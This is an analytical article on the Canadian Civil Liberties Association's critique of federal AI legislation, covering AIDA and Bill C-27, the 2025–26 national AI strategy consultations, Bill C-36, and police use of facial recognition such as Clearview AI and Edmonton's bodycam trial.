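# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's rights-based approach to regulating AI in Canada

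## What is the CCLA, and which Canadian AI proposals has it responded to?

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is an independent, non-profit human rights organization that has worked across Canada since 1964. It works on criminal justice, equality, privacy and constitutional freedoms, and since 2023 it has regularly criticized the federal government's plans for artificial intelligence. The CCLA takes a rights-based approach to AI, judging each use by whether it respects the rights people already hold, regardless of its economic value. The BC Civil Liberties Association, which often signs the same letters, is a separate organization.

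The CCLA works through advocacy, research and litigation. Most of its work on federal AI bills has been advocacy, through briefs to parliamentary committees, petitions and open letters. As part of its research, it released a detailed critique of Bill C-22, a federal surveillance bill, in June 2026 with two researchers from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. In court, it often acts as an intervener, which means judges let it argue a point in someone else's case. The CCLA's *Privacy Law Reform* page gives the example of Nour Marakah, whose text messages police had taken from another person's phone. The CCLA argued that written messages deserve the same privacy as spoken ones, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed. According to its *Surveillance & Technology* page, the CCLA also intervened in the Kawall case, on police use of facial recognition, at the Ontario Court of Appeal in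 March 2026.

Daniel Konikoff and Tamir Israel have done most of the CCLA's public speaking on AI. Konikoff led its work on the 2023 federal bill as interim director of its privacy, technology and surveillance program. Israel, who now directs the program, has spoken for the association on AI in 2026.

Many of the CCLA's arguments rest on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that since 1982 has guaranteed, among other things, equality, free expression and protection against unreasonable search. The Charter binds legislatures and governments, including the police, but not private companies. Someone whom the police track with facial recognition can bring a Charter claim against them, but someone tracked the same way by a shopping mall must rely on ordinary statutes, mainly privacy and human rights laws. What Parliament writes into a statute on commercial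 AI therefore matters a good deal.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Parliament's first attempt at such a statute was Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an omnibus bill in three parts: a new privacy law for business, a tribunal to go with it, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA.

AIDA covered AI in international and interprovincial trade, which meant the private sector. It expressly excluded the Minister of National Defence and the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Its main duties fell on companies responsible for a "high-impact system", and each company would first assess for itself whether its system qualified. If it did, the company had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or "biased output", check that its safeguards were being followed, and publish a plain-language description of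 the system on a website.

The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which Cabinet can make and change without a vote in Parliament. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would enforce the law. The minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had drafted the bill and was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

### From "heavily amend" to "withdraw"

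In July 2023 the CCLA launched a petition titled "AI Regulation Needs to Put Human Rights First". It demanded eight revisions to AIDA, including a statutory definition of high-impact systems, notice to people when companies or public bodies use AI, a transfer of oversight to the Privacy Commissioner (the independent officer of Parliament who oversees federal privacy law), and a moratorium on facial recognition in Canadian industries until proper rules existed. By September more than 6,500 people had signed.

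On 12 September 2023, the CCLA sent the House of Commons committee studying the bill its fullest text on AI regulation, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023). Of its 23 recommendations, nine concerned the privacy law, one the tribunal and thirteen AIDA. The CCLA said that if Parliament was "not going to scrap AIDA entirely", it had to amend the act heavily, and most of the thirteen AIDA recommendations set out how to do so, clause by clause. They would have widened what counted as harm under the act, written the key definitions into the statute, created an independent regulator, extended the law to government and security agencies, and required regular parliamentary review.

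The three also doubted that the bill contained enough to amend. They wrote that so much of it depended on regulations nobody had drafted that AIDA amounted to "an expression of intent to make a law". The objection was partly about democracy, because members of Parliament and outside groups have far less chance to examine and improve a definition that cabinet settles later than one written into a bill. The minister's office had defended the arrangement as flexibility for a fast-moving technology. The CCLA replied that rules do little to protect rights if the government of the day can easily rewrite them.

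Thirteen days later the CCLA signed a firmer statement, the *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). The signatories, 19 organizations and 26 individuals, mainly asked the government to remove AIDA from Bill C-27. They thought a separate and better AI law could still take effect in 2025, the date ISED was already working towards. In case the government kept AIDA in the bill, they also listed the changes they considered essential, which overlap heavily with the CCLA's own proposals. In the CCLA's accompanying press release, Konikoff said that AIDA was "not fit" to protect rights while technology was changing quickly.

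In late 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments, which Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada's AI legislation* (2024) summarized. They sorted high-impact systems into classes: employment, provision of services, biometric information, content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts, and law enforcement. They also moved powers of investigation and audit from the minister to a new AI and Data Commissioner, who would still sit inside ISED.

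These concessions met some of the CCLA's requests, but its position hardened. On 25 April 2024 it joined 60 organizations, companies, experts and academics in calling on Champagne to withdraw AIDA from the bill and hold a full public consultation. The CCLA (2024) called the act "a disaster for privacy and human rights" and Parliament's "hasty, confusing and rushed" review a disaster for democracy.

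The CCLA's position changed only modestly between September 2023 and April 2024. Its own submission had already raised scrapping AIDA as an option, and the letter of 25 September had already asked for AIDA to be removed. By the following spring, the headline demand no longer included heavy amendment as a fallback. The detailed amendments are the CCLA's own work, but it made the calls for removal and withdrawal jointly with others, and OpenMedia, a digital rights group, led the 2024 call. The signatories did not oppose having an AI law, but they wanted a different one, developed through a different process.

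### The complaint about consultation

The CCLA objected from the beginning to how the government developed AIDA. Its petition said that AIDA "was made with virtually no consultation" and that the government had left out civil society experts. The September letter called the lack of broad public deliberation, before and after the bill appeared, anti-democratic.

ISED rejected this, telling Future of Good that it had held more than 300 engagements with academics, industry, civil society and human rights groups. It supplied a list of 315 meetings. Microsoft appears on the list 15 times, the Canadian Bankers Association and the Canadian Marketing Association 12 times each, and Amazon six times. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also appears 15 times, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission appears twice.

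The list shows that officials met some critics, including the Citizen Lab and the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, an ally of the CCLA. But it begins in June 2022, the month the government tabled the bill, so it cannot disprove the petition's charge that nobody outside government had a say while ISED was writing it. The 315 meetings were also private, rather than part of a public process in which a nurse or a tenant could take part.

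The Assembly of First Nations raised a separate complaint, telling the committee that there had been no nation-to-nation consultation and warning of litigation. This is probably why the CCLA also said in April 2024 that the process was a disaster for "Reconciliation", the Canadian term for repairing relations with Indigenous peoples.

Champagne wrote that if Parliament failed to act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". His view of the timing has proved more accurate than that of the signatories who expected a better law by 2025. But Parliament never acted on the call to withdraw AIDA. The committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause when the prorogation of 6 January 2025 ended the parliamentary session and killed the bill, as Mondaq's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) recounts.

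### A "national sprint" and a rival consultation

In May 2025 the CCLA joined 13 other civil society groups in asking the new government to overhaul its approach to digital policy. In October 2025 Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, opened a 30-day public consultation on a national AI strategy and appointed a task force to advise on it.

In a January 2026 press release, the CCLA renewed its earlier complaint, this time objecting that the task force leaned heavily towards industry, that the 30-day consultation shut out many of the people AI affects most, that the survey questions favoured economic benefits over harms, and that the government was using AI to assess the answers. An open letter backed by more than 160 organizations and experts had made the same case in the autumn. In a version dated 6 November, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject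 "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), the signatories told ministers that they "protest and reject" the whole approach.

The government's official *Summary of Inputs* reports more than 11,300 participants. About 83% of those who responded online did so as individuals, and 52% identified themselves as interested Canadians. Business representatives made up 19%, and privacy advocates and legal professionals 2%. These figures weaken the claim that the deadline kept the public out. They don't weaken the objections to the task force or to the survey's wording, since many people can respond to a survey even if its questions are slanted.

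The critics also set up an alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, which the CCLA helped to launch on 21 January 2026. It invited anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis. The deadline was 15 March, but the organizers kept the consultation open until 23 March, according to an email by Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. By then the protest letter had 275 signatories. On 30 March the organizers sent the results to the prime minister and the two responsible ministers. *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (Future of Good, 2026) reported that the submissions covered subjects from job losses to AI in immigration and policing. Several came out of group discussions, so more than 65 people were involved, but the exercise was still far smaller than the government consultation it was meant to correct.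 The submissions are valuable for their content, but they are no better a measure of public opinion than the government's consultation.

The CCLA does not appear to have filed its own submission to either consultation. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists its posts on the subject up to April 2026, has an entry for the launch of the People's Consultation but none for a brief to either consultation. The page does list a January 2024 submission to an earlier federal consultation on generative AI and copyright. The CCLA may have filed a brief without posting it. Supporters of the protest did not have to write one, as Fenwick (2025) assured potential signatories in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI* that signing the letter did not commit them to taking part.

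The 2023 submission is still the best source for the CCLA's detailed proposals, even though the bill it addresses never became law. The CCLA's more recent views appear in shorter pieces. In a post for Data Privacy Day, on 28 January 2026, it criticized the government's "adoption first" approach to AI and singled out a provision in Bill C-15, the federal budget bill. As the CCLA read it, the provision could let the government exempt any company or agency from almost any federal law for up to six years if the government believed this would encourage innovation, competition or growth. The CCLA feared that AI would be tested on millions of people in real-world settings without the usual privacy rules.

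### "AI for All" and Bill C-36

The government published its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It centres on AI adoption, public trust and Canadian control over the technology, and promises investment in computing power, skills, commercialization, health data and open-source AI. *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy* welcomed these commitments, many of which CIPPIC, a public-interest legal clinic, had urged the government to make.

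Bill C-36, the first major bill under the strategy, followed eleven days later. It would replace Canada's private-sector privacy law with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow et al., 2026) presents the bill as a continuation of "AI for All". The bill revives the privacy part of Bill C-27 without AIDA. The CCLA and its allies had asked for this separation in 2023, but they had also wanted a better AI law alongside the privacy bill.

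The CCLA responded the next day, 16 June 2026. It credited the bill with overdue enforcement powers and a transparency measure on algorithmic decisions, but argued that broad exceptions for business weakened both. It also criticized a "marked absence of any effective protections" on AI. Israel said that the bill offered "scant constraints on AI" and made commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in applying the law.

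Bill C-36 had reached second reading, the debate on a bill's general principle, by the summer, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). In late October, Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who had signed the 2023 letter against AIDA, still counted AI regulation and privacy reform among the matters under debate in Parliament (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026). In early December he appeared before a Commons committee on C-34, a social media bill. One of his concerns was how many issues the bill leaves to regulation (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026), much the same objection that the CCLA had raised to AIDA three years earlier.

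## Which harms should an AI law recognise, and should it bind government and police?

The CCLA begins its criticism of AIDA with privacy, which it calls a "gateway right" because people need it to use their other rights. Someone who expects the police to identify every face at a demonstration may stay at home, losing some freedom of assembly even though nobody has banned the demonstration. Konikoff and colleagues applied this idea to the bill's definition of harm. AIDA required companies to reduce only the risks of harm covered by that definition, which did not mention privacy.

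### What AIDA counted as harm

Section 5 of the bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual (Thomasen, 2023). The CCLA objected to the short list of injuries and to the limiting of each one to "an individual".

One of the CCLA's examples was Cadillac Fairview, a company that owns shopping malls. The CCLA says the company collected 5 million photos of shoppers without their consent and used facial recognition to analyse their age and gender. Few shoppers could have shown an injury or a financial loss, and most presumably never knew about the cameras. AIDA would have applied to such a company, but it is hard to see what "harm" it would have required the company to reduce.

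The CCLA's recommendation 11 would have written privacy into AIDA's purpose clause as a fundamental human right. Recommendation 12 would have widened the definition of harm to cover "material or immaterial" harms, including threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy. Recommendation 13 would have added harm to groups and made biased output a harm in itself, and recommendation 14 would have removed an exception for bias that a company could justify.

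The CCLA took the words "material or immaterial" from the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. The words appear in the act's recitals, the introductory text that explains a law's aims. This makes them an awkward model for the CCLA, which complained that Bill C-27 acknowledged privacy mainly in its preamble. However, a binding article in the final EU act requires developers of high-risk systems to analyse risks to fundamental rights, which is closer to what the CCLA wanted.

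Bill C-27 already dealt with privacy in its first part, the new privacy law for business, and AIDA also covered privacy more than the CCLA suggested. The bill summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) includes a prohibition on using illegally obtained personal information to develop or run an AI system. But the prohibition applied only if someone had obtained the information through an offence, and most breaches of Canada's private-sector privacy law are not offences. Privacy law also leaves out some of what the CCLA meant by dignity. For example, a hiring tool that scores applicants' facial expressions with their consent may degrade them without giving rise to a privacy complaint.

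To explain why companies would overlook such harms, the CCLA cited law professor Margot Kaminski's criticism of "risk regulation", in which organizations estimate a technology's risks and then reduce them. According to the CCLA, she argues that this method tends to undervalue harms that are hard or impossible to measure, such as those to dignity, autonomy or democratic society, and that it can hide value judgments behind decisions that look scientific. For example, a company may record the risk of lost anonymity as small or leave it out because it can't put a figure on it as it can for lost wages.

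Kaminski's critique also applies to some of the CCLA's own proposals. If Parliament had added dignity to the list of harms, companies would have had to consider it, but they would still have estimated for themselves how much their products harmed it. Fixed prohibitions avoid that problem because they apply regardless of anyone's estimate. The CCLA also asked for a category of "unacceptable systems" on the EU model, which addresses Kaminski's critique better than expanding the definition of harm does.

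### Harm to groups

Harm to a community is even harder to measure. The CCLA argued that Canadian law typically relies on quantitative evidence, so a definition built around individuals would make group harm unduly difficult to prove. It pointed to studies in which facial recognition disproportionately misidentified members of racialized communities. Such errors harm the people misidentified and can also widen disparities between communities.

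The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group made a broader argument in its *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which included collective rights such as language, cultural and labour rights. It also objected to AI that sorts whole categories of travellers or refugee claimants by assessed risk.

According to the law firm McMillan, the government's companion document to AIDA acknowledged that some groups, such as children, might be more susceptible to harm and would need specific protection. AIDA would still have counted harm to each child individually, rather than to children as a group.

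Brenda McPhail, who directed the CCLA's privacy program before Konikoff, had already described a harm that this way of counting would miss. In her *Oral Submission to the Standing Committee on Access to Information*, McPhail (2022) warned MPs that facial recognition might become more dangerous if it became equally accurate on all faces, because police already disproportionately scrutinize the people it now misidentifies. A perfectly accurate tool might produce no biased output. But if police used it mainly in Black neighbourhoods, they would still watch residents there more closely than everyone else, a harm that AIDA did not clearly cover.

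The CCLA did not say which communities could claim group harm, what evidence they would need or who would speak for them. Its amendment would have recognized group harm but left these questions to regulators, although it criticized the government for doing the same elsewhere in the bill. The government did not take up the idea. The amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee in November covered five areas, but not the definition of harm.

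### Can biased output ever be justified?

AIDA handled discrimination through the separate concept of biased output, defined as output that "adversely differentiates", directly or indirectly and "without justification", on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability. The CCLA wanted to delete "without justification". It called it "inappropriate, unacceptable, and anti-rights" to suggest that bias against a member of an equity-seeking group (the Canadian term for groups that face discrimination) could be justified.

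Canadian human rights law does not go that far. The Canadian Human Rights Act also refers to adverse differentiation, but it provides defences. An employer can rely on a genuine occupational requirement, and a service provider on a genuine justification, if accommodating the person would cause undue hardship in terms of health, safety or cost. A railway that refuses to let people with very poor eyesight drive trains treats them adversely because of a disability, but it does not break the law if drivers need good sight and no accommodation would work. Software that applied the same requirement to job applications would affect the same people in the same way.

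The act also permits equity programs, but the CCLA's amendment would not have endangered them. The second sentence of AIDA's definition excluded output meant to prevent or reduce disadvantages suffered by a group. A tool that matched Indigenous students with scholarships reserved for them would have stayed outside the definition even without the disputed words.

The deletion would also have had milder effects than the CCLA's language suggests. AIDA only required companies to reduce the risk of biased output, so the railway would have had to examine its eyesight rule and look for ways to soften the effect. Human rights law already requires much the same. The main problem would have been confusion, since recommendation 13 would have labelled a lawful safety requirement a harm.

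The CCLA had a stronger argument about who would define a justification. Section 36(a) left that to regulations, and the CCLA feared that companies would hide discrimination behind "pre-approved" excuses. Under human rights law, an employer has to prove its defence for the particular rule it applied. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected a running test for forest firefighters in British Columbia, which most women failed, because the government had not shown that the work required it. AIDA had no such safeguard. Parliament could have added one by tying "justification" to the existing defences in the Canadian Human Rights Act, which would have addressed the CCLA's fear while recognising that the law allows some defences.

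### Must privacy always prevail over commercial interests?

The CCLA was equally absolute about business, writing that individual privacy "should—and must—prevail over commercial interests". It was mainly criticising the privacy part of Bill C-27. One clause would let a company use personal information without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any adverse effect on the person. The company would do the weighing itself, and the CCLA expected it to decide in its own favour.

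The CCLA's proposed amendments were less absolute than its slogan and would still have allowed some commercial uses of data without consent. They would have removed the "legitimate interest" exception and taken business needs and benefits out of the test for appropriate uses. But they kept three other exceptions, which let companies use information without consent to provide something a customer had requested, to secure their networks and to keep their products safe. In its conclusion, the CCLA wrote that commercial interests must be "reconciled" with human rights.

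Recommendation 5 would have required more of companies. One test in the bill was whether a company could achieve its purpose by less intrusive means "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits", and the CCLA wanted to delete the quoted words. Because the CCLA proposed no limit on cost, a shop might then have had to choose the less intrusive way of preventing theft even if it cost ten times as much.

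The litigation over Clearview AI shows that a balancing test can lead to rulings against commercial facial recognition. Clearview, an American company, copied billions of photos from websites and social media, built a facial recognition database from them and sold access to it. In February 2021, the federal, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec privacy commissioners concluded that it had broken the law in all four jurisdictions, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI Inc v British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta* reports that an Alberta court later held that a reasonable person would not consider mass identification for profit appropriate, even when the photos were public. On 18 February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal also upheld that province's findings against the company, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026).

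Clearview lost under laws that use a reasonableness standard, so weighing privacy against business interests does not always favour business, at least when someone other than the company does the weighing. The Alberta court also ruled against the privacy regulator on one point, holding that the province's narrow exception for publicly available information restricted free expression too much, partly because the rule could apply to ordinary search engines. Companies have a constitutional right to free expression in Canada, and a law that always put privacy first would conflict with it. The CCLA's position is easier to defend as a strong presumption in favour of privacy, which a company could not overcome merely by showing that a use of data is profitable.

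### The case for covering the state

Cabinet could have extended AIDA's exclusion of defence and intelligence bodies to other federal or provincial departments and agencies by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, according to the text quoted by ICLMG. The exclusion did not name police forces, but they fell outside the act because its main part regulated the private sector.

The CCLA's recommendations 20 to 22 would have deleted the exclusion and extended the act to the public sector, including national security and public safety bodies. The CCLA conceded that Canada has traditionally written separate privacy laws for business and government, but argued that AI makes the two sectors harder to separate because public bodies buy tools that private companies build.

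Clearview is the CCLA's best evidence for this. The association says the company had scraped 3 billion images and that police forces across the country used its product. The CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting* describes how it asked nine police services about Clearview. The Ontario Provincial Police and the Edmonton and Halifax forces replied that they had no matching records, and journalists then revealed that all three were using Clearview. Eight of the nine services turned out to be users. Alberta OIPC's *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service’s Use of Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (2020) confirms that the Edmonton force had not been forthcoming, and that its use of Clearview emerged only after a data breach affected the company's client list.

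In June 2021 the federal Privacy Commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had broken privacy law by using Clearview. The RCMP disputed that the law required it to check how a supplier had gathered its data. Existing law therefore covered both the company and the RCMP, but it was applied only after the searches had taken place.

The CCLA's other example is weaker. Citing a newspaper opinion article, it wrote that misused facial recognition had played a role in the government's decision to revoke the refugee status of a Black woman from Africa. People in such cases may struggle to establish whether officials used the technology at all. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), the government would not disclose how it had matched photographs of two Somali women with those of Kenyan citizens, and the Federal Court set aside the decision to strip them of refugee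 status. Such secrecy is a good argument for requiring officials to tell people when they have used AI on them, but it also means that nobody outside government knows how common the problem is.

### The moratorium and the police trials

The CCLA's 2023 petition sought a moratorium on facial recognition only in industry, but the association's earlier demands went further. In May 2019 its executive director recommended a moratorium on future use of the technology, which he called an illegal, warrantless search of innocent people. In July 2020 the association co-signed a letter calling for a ban on facial recognition surveillance by federal police and intelligence agencies.

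In 2022 McPhail asked Parliament to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance and to suspend more targeted uses, "particularly for policing purposes", until a law provided a clear legal framework, rigorous accountability and transparency, independent oversight and effective enforcement. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the CCLA said it cared most about police and national security uses, where mistakes can change a person's life, but preferred a general moratorium because private vendors sell to public bodies. The petition's wording is probably narrower because the bill it addressed covered only the private sector.

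Police forces are already testing AI without such a law. In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service began a trial of body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of nearly 7,000 people, according to Police1's *Canada PD pilot program tests bodycams equipped with facial recognition technology*. Six years earlier, the cameras' manufacturer, Axon, had said that police use of facial recognition raised serious ethical concerns, according to the Daily Herald.

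Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that 50 officers wore the facial recognition body cameras and that Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the force needed her approval first. The police replied that a trial did not require her approval. They had sent her a privacy assessment and promised to review the results before any further testing in 2026, according to their statement on MunicipalInfoNet (2025). Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada.

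Ottawa's police plan a more limited use of facial recognition, giving the software to five analysts and treating a match as a lead that does not confirm anyone's identity, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*. The legal basis for even this kind of search is uncertain. Ontario's privacy commissioner told MPs that police must first establish that they have lawful authority to use facial recognition and that this "cannot be assumed", according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

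The Kawall case, in which the CCLA intervened, shows that the courts may offer little protection in the meantime. Police photographed Keenan Kawall in a parking lot and later, during an assault investigation, ran the picture through facial recognition software. The software returned 193 possible matches, and someone picked him out by eye. According to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *R. v. Kawall* (2026), the trial judge found that the officer had broken Ontario's rules on collecting identifying information but had not violated the Charter, largely because Kawall was in a public place. The CCLA called the practice "technological carding", after the police habit of stopping people without suspicion to record who they are.

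The appeal court let the CCLA argue about privacy but not about racial bias. The judge said the case contained no evidence of bias, and that the academic articles the CCLA relied on had not been tested in court. A court in a Charter case can settle only the issues raised by the facts before it, which strengthens the argument for a statute. The ruling also shows that the CCLA's general claims about biased policing still need proof in the particular case.

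In August 2026, responding to new surveillance tools for Montréal's police, the CCLA asked for "binding rules and independent scrutiny" and warned that Canadian police forces were already testing live facial recognition on body cameras. The response did not repeat the call for a moratorium, but the milder wording does not necessarily mean the CCLA's policy has changed. Its facial recognition page still opposes using the technology, especially for law enforcement, until the risks have been fully assessed.

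### Could a federal AI law bind the police?

The main legal objection to the CCLA's plan is that AIDA was based on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade. A city police force searching for a suspect is not engaged in trade, and the provinces are responsible for most local policing. Rewriting the purpose clause, as recommendation 21 proposed, would not have given Parliament a power it lacked. The objection is a good one for the Edmonton and Ottawa police, but it does not explain why the bill left out the RCMP, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which Parliament can regulate directly under its other powers.

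Parliament can also regulate the companies that sell to the police. The minister's 2023 amendments moved in this direction by classing AI for law enforcement as high-impact. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), which the CCLA did not sign, proposed treating defence and intelligence uses the same way and banning the worst of them. For the public sector more generally, it suggested updating the Privacy Act, the federal law on government's handling of personal information. That would fit the Canadian division between public and private law better than extending a trade statute to government, and it would still meet much of the CCLA's demand.

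Since 2019, the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to assess the impact of systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as those on visas or benefits, and to tell the people affected. The CCLA's submission does not discuss the directive, so it may leave the impression that federal officials can use AI without rules. But the directive exempts national security systems and does not bind provincial or city police. It also deals with administrative decisions rather than investigative steps such as matching a suspect's face. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

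## Who should enforce AI law, and how could a person challenge an AI decision?

AIDA, too, would have left much of the power with ministers, and some with the companies it regulated. The CCLA's proposed remedies gave more detail about who should hold that power than about what a person could do after an AI system treated them badly.

### The minister as regulator

Konikoff and colleagues objected to letting ISED both write the rules and enforce them. If ISED had subsidized a Canadian company whose hiring software turned out to reject older applicants, the minister who had announced the subsidy would also have decided whether to order an audit. Even a fair-minded minister would have struggled to convince the rejected applicants that the decision was impartial.

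Recommendation 17 offered Parliament a choice between an independent regulator and shared oversight with the Privacy Commissioner. The CCLA's petition had gone further, asking for a full transfer to the commissioner and more money for that office. Shared oversight is the weakest of these options, since the minister would have kept part of the power and the CCLA did not say who would prevail in a disagreement. The drawback of a full transfer is that the Privacy Commissioner's expertise is in personal information, and some AI harms, such as an injury caused by a faulty warehouse robot, may not involve any.

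The CCLA did not describe the independent regulator it had in mind, but its comments on the privacy tribunal in the same bill suggest what it meant by independence. Recommendation 10 would have stopped the minister from recommending tribunal members, required a judge's order before the tribunal could keep a ruling confidential, and allowed appeals to a court. The minister's 2023 amendments, which kept the proposed AI and Data Commissioner inside ISED, would have provided much less independence.

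### Who decides what is high-impact?

AIDA's toughest duties applied only to high-impact systems, so a company could have avoided them by concluding that its system did not qualify. The CCLA feared that some companies would do this, and its recommendation 18 would have given the assessment to an independent third party.

Outside assessment would have been expensive, because companies had to assess every AI system to determine which were high-impact. A small retailer might have needed an outside assessor to confirm that its spam filter was not. The CCLA did not say who would accredit or pay the assessors, and an assessor who depends on companies for work has a reason to give them favourable results.

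The EU's AI Act, the CCLA's usual model, is less demanding on this point because it lets most developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. A developer who believes a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must document that conclusion and register the system. This gives the regulator a record to inspect without requiring an outside assessor.

A clear definition in the statute would also have removed much of the need for third parties. The CCLA complained that nobody could tell whether "high-impact" meant the systems that did the most harm, affected the most people or had the most business users. If the act had named hiring software, a company selling it could hardly have claimed that the definition excluded its product. The minister's amended list of classes, which included employment, was an improvement in this respect.

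### Statute or regulation?

Recommendation 15 asked Parliament to define high-impact systems by their potential for harm and to add other risk tiers modelled on the EU's. According to the CCLA's summary, the EU proposal banned systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. It required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the law's requirements, and limited-risk systems to meet transparency rules. It placed no restrictions on minimal-risk systems. The CCLA's own list of tiers is less clear because it includes "low high-impact systems", presumably a slip for low-impact ones.

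Events gave some support to the minister's argument that regulations would be more flexible. Bill C-27 was five months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CCLA itself remarked on how much AI had changed since the government tabled the bill. Parliament is also slow to update its laws. Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the private-sector privacy law, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. If Parliament had written a poor definition of high-impact systems into AIDA, correcting it might have taken years.

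In recommendation 23, the CCLA called for annual reporting and periodic review by Parliament. It conceded that this "may seem cumbersome" but thought it necessary to protect rights from newer technologies. It did not say how often the reviews should take place. Parliament would still have had to pass an amendment to change the law after a review.

The EU legislated a list of high-risk uses but allowed the European Commission to update it under set criteria, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states. Canada could let cabinet add uses by regulation but require a vote in Parliament to remove any. That would give the government most of the speed it wanted while preventing cabinet from quietly weakening protections, which was the change the CCLA feared most.

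### From notice to remedy

An independent regulator is of limited use to people who don't know that AI has affected them. The CCLA argued that people cannot sue or complain about a process they don't understand or have never heard of. The Senate of Canada's human rights committee, which studied AI between February and May 2026, calls for a human rights-based approach in its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The committee's concerns include "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms," workplace surveillance and algorithmic discrimination.

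To contest a decision, a person first needs to know that AI was involved. AIDA required companies to describe their high-impact systems on a public website, which the CCLA called "a good start". It also wanted companies to tell the people affected. For example, a hospital would tell patients before entering their information into a diagnostic system, and anyone planning to use artists' work to create AI-generated art would tell the artists first.

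The CCLA also wrote that people should be able to opt out of the use of AI in decisions about them, but none of its 23 recommendations mentions this, and neither does the petition. The CCLA did not say whether a human would have to make the decision instead, how long that could take or whether the company could charge for it. Some uses would need exceptions, since a bank could not detect fraud if fraudsters could opt out of the software that looks for it.

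Recommendation 19 was more specific about explanations. Under it, companies would disclose how a system reached its decisions, what data they had trained it on and how accurate it was. The last two would help a researcher or regulator more than a rejected applicant, because a system's overall accuracy does not show whether it was right about a particular person.

The CCLA proposed the least on complaints and remedies. None of its AIDA recommendations would have given people a right to complain to the regulator, to have a human reconsider a decision, or to sue for compensation. The CCLA seems to have assumed that transparency would let people use existing legal routes.

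The privacy part of Bill C-27 contained some of the missing steps. Runa Angus, a government official, told MPs that organizations would have to tell people they were using automated decision systems and explain a decision on request (openparliament.ca). The privacy part also included a limited right to sue. The rules on automated decisions came closer to what the CCLA wanted for individuals than anything in AIDA, but none of its recommendations dealt with them.

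### Should every AI system come with a notice?

Recommendation 19 would have applied transparency duties to all AI systems, including those with little impact. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency*, which makes recommendations for the national AI strategy, argues instead for a proportionate, risk-based approach "rather than labelling every use of AI".

The bar association's argument is more convincing. AI now corrects spelling, sorts email and plans delivery routes, and if each of these uses came with a notice, people would soon ignore them all, including the notice that software had rejected their job application. The CCLA's proposal also went further than the EU law it cited as a model, which the CCLA itself described as placing no restrictions on minimal-risk systems.

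But a proportionate rule again raises the CCLA's question of who classifies AI uses. If companies decide which uses are important enough to disclose, they may leave out the embarrassing ones. Parliament could avoid this by basing the duty to disclose on a fact that companies can't easily dispute, such as whether the system helped decide if a person got a job, a loan or a home. The patient in the CCLA's example would still receive a notice, but people using a spell checker would not.

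### A refused loan under Bill C-36

Bill C-36 takes roughly this approach to explanations. Suppose Amina applies to a bank for a car loan, the bank's software recommends refusing her, and a loan officer follows the recommendation. The bill covers banks, and it defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, according to the text in Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026). Its rules would therefore apply even though an employee made the final decision.

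Amina would get only weak notice. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law* explains that organizations must give a general account of their automated systems in their public privacy policies, so she would have to find the policy and work out that one of the systems had probably assessed her. The rights that Gowling WLG describes in the bill's section on automated decisions also don't include a right to refuse an automated assessment.

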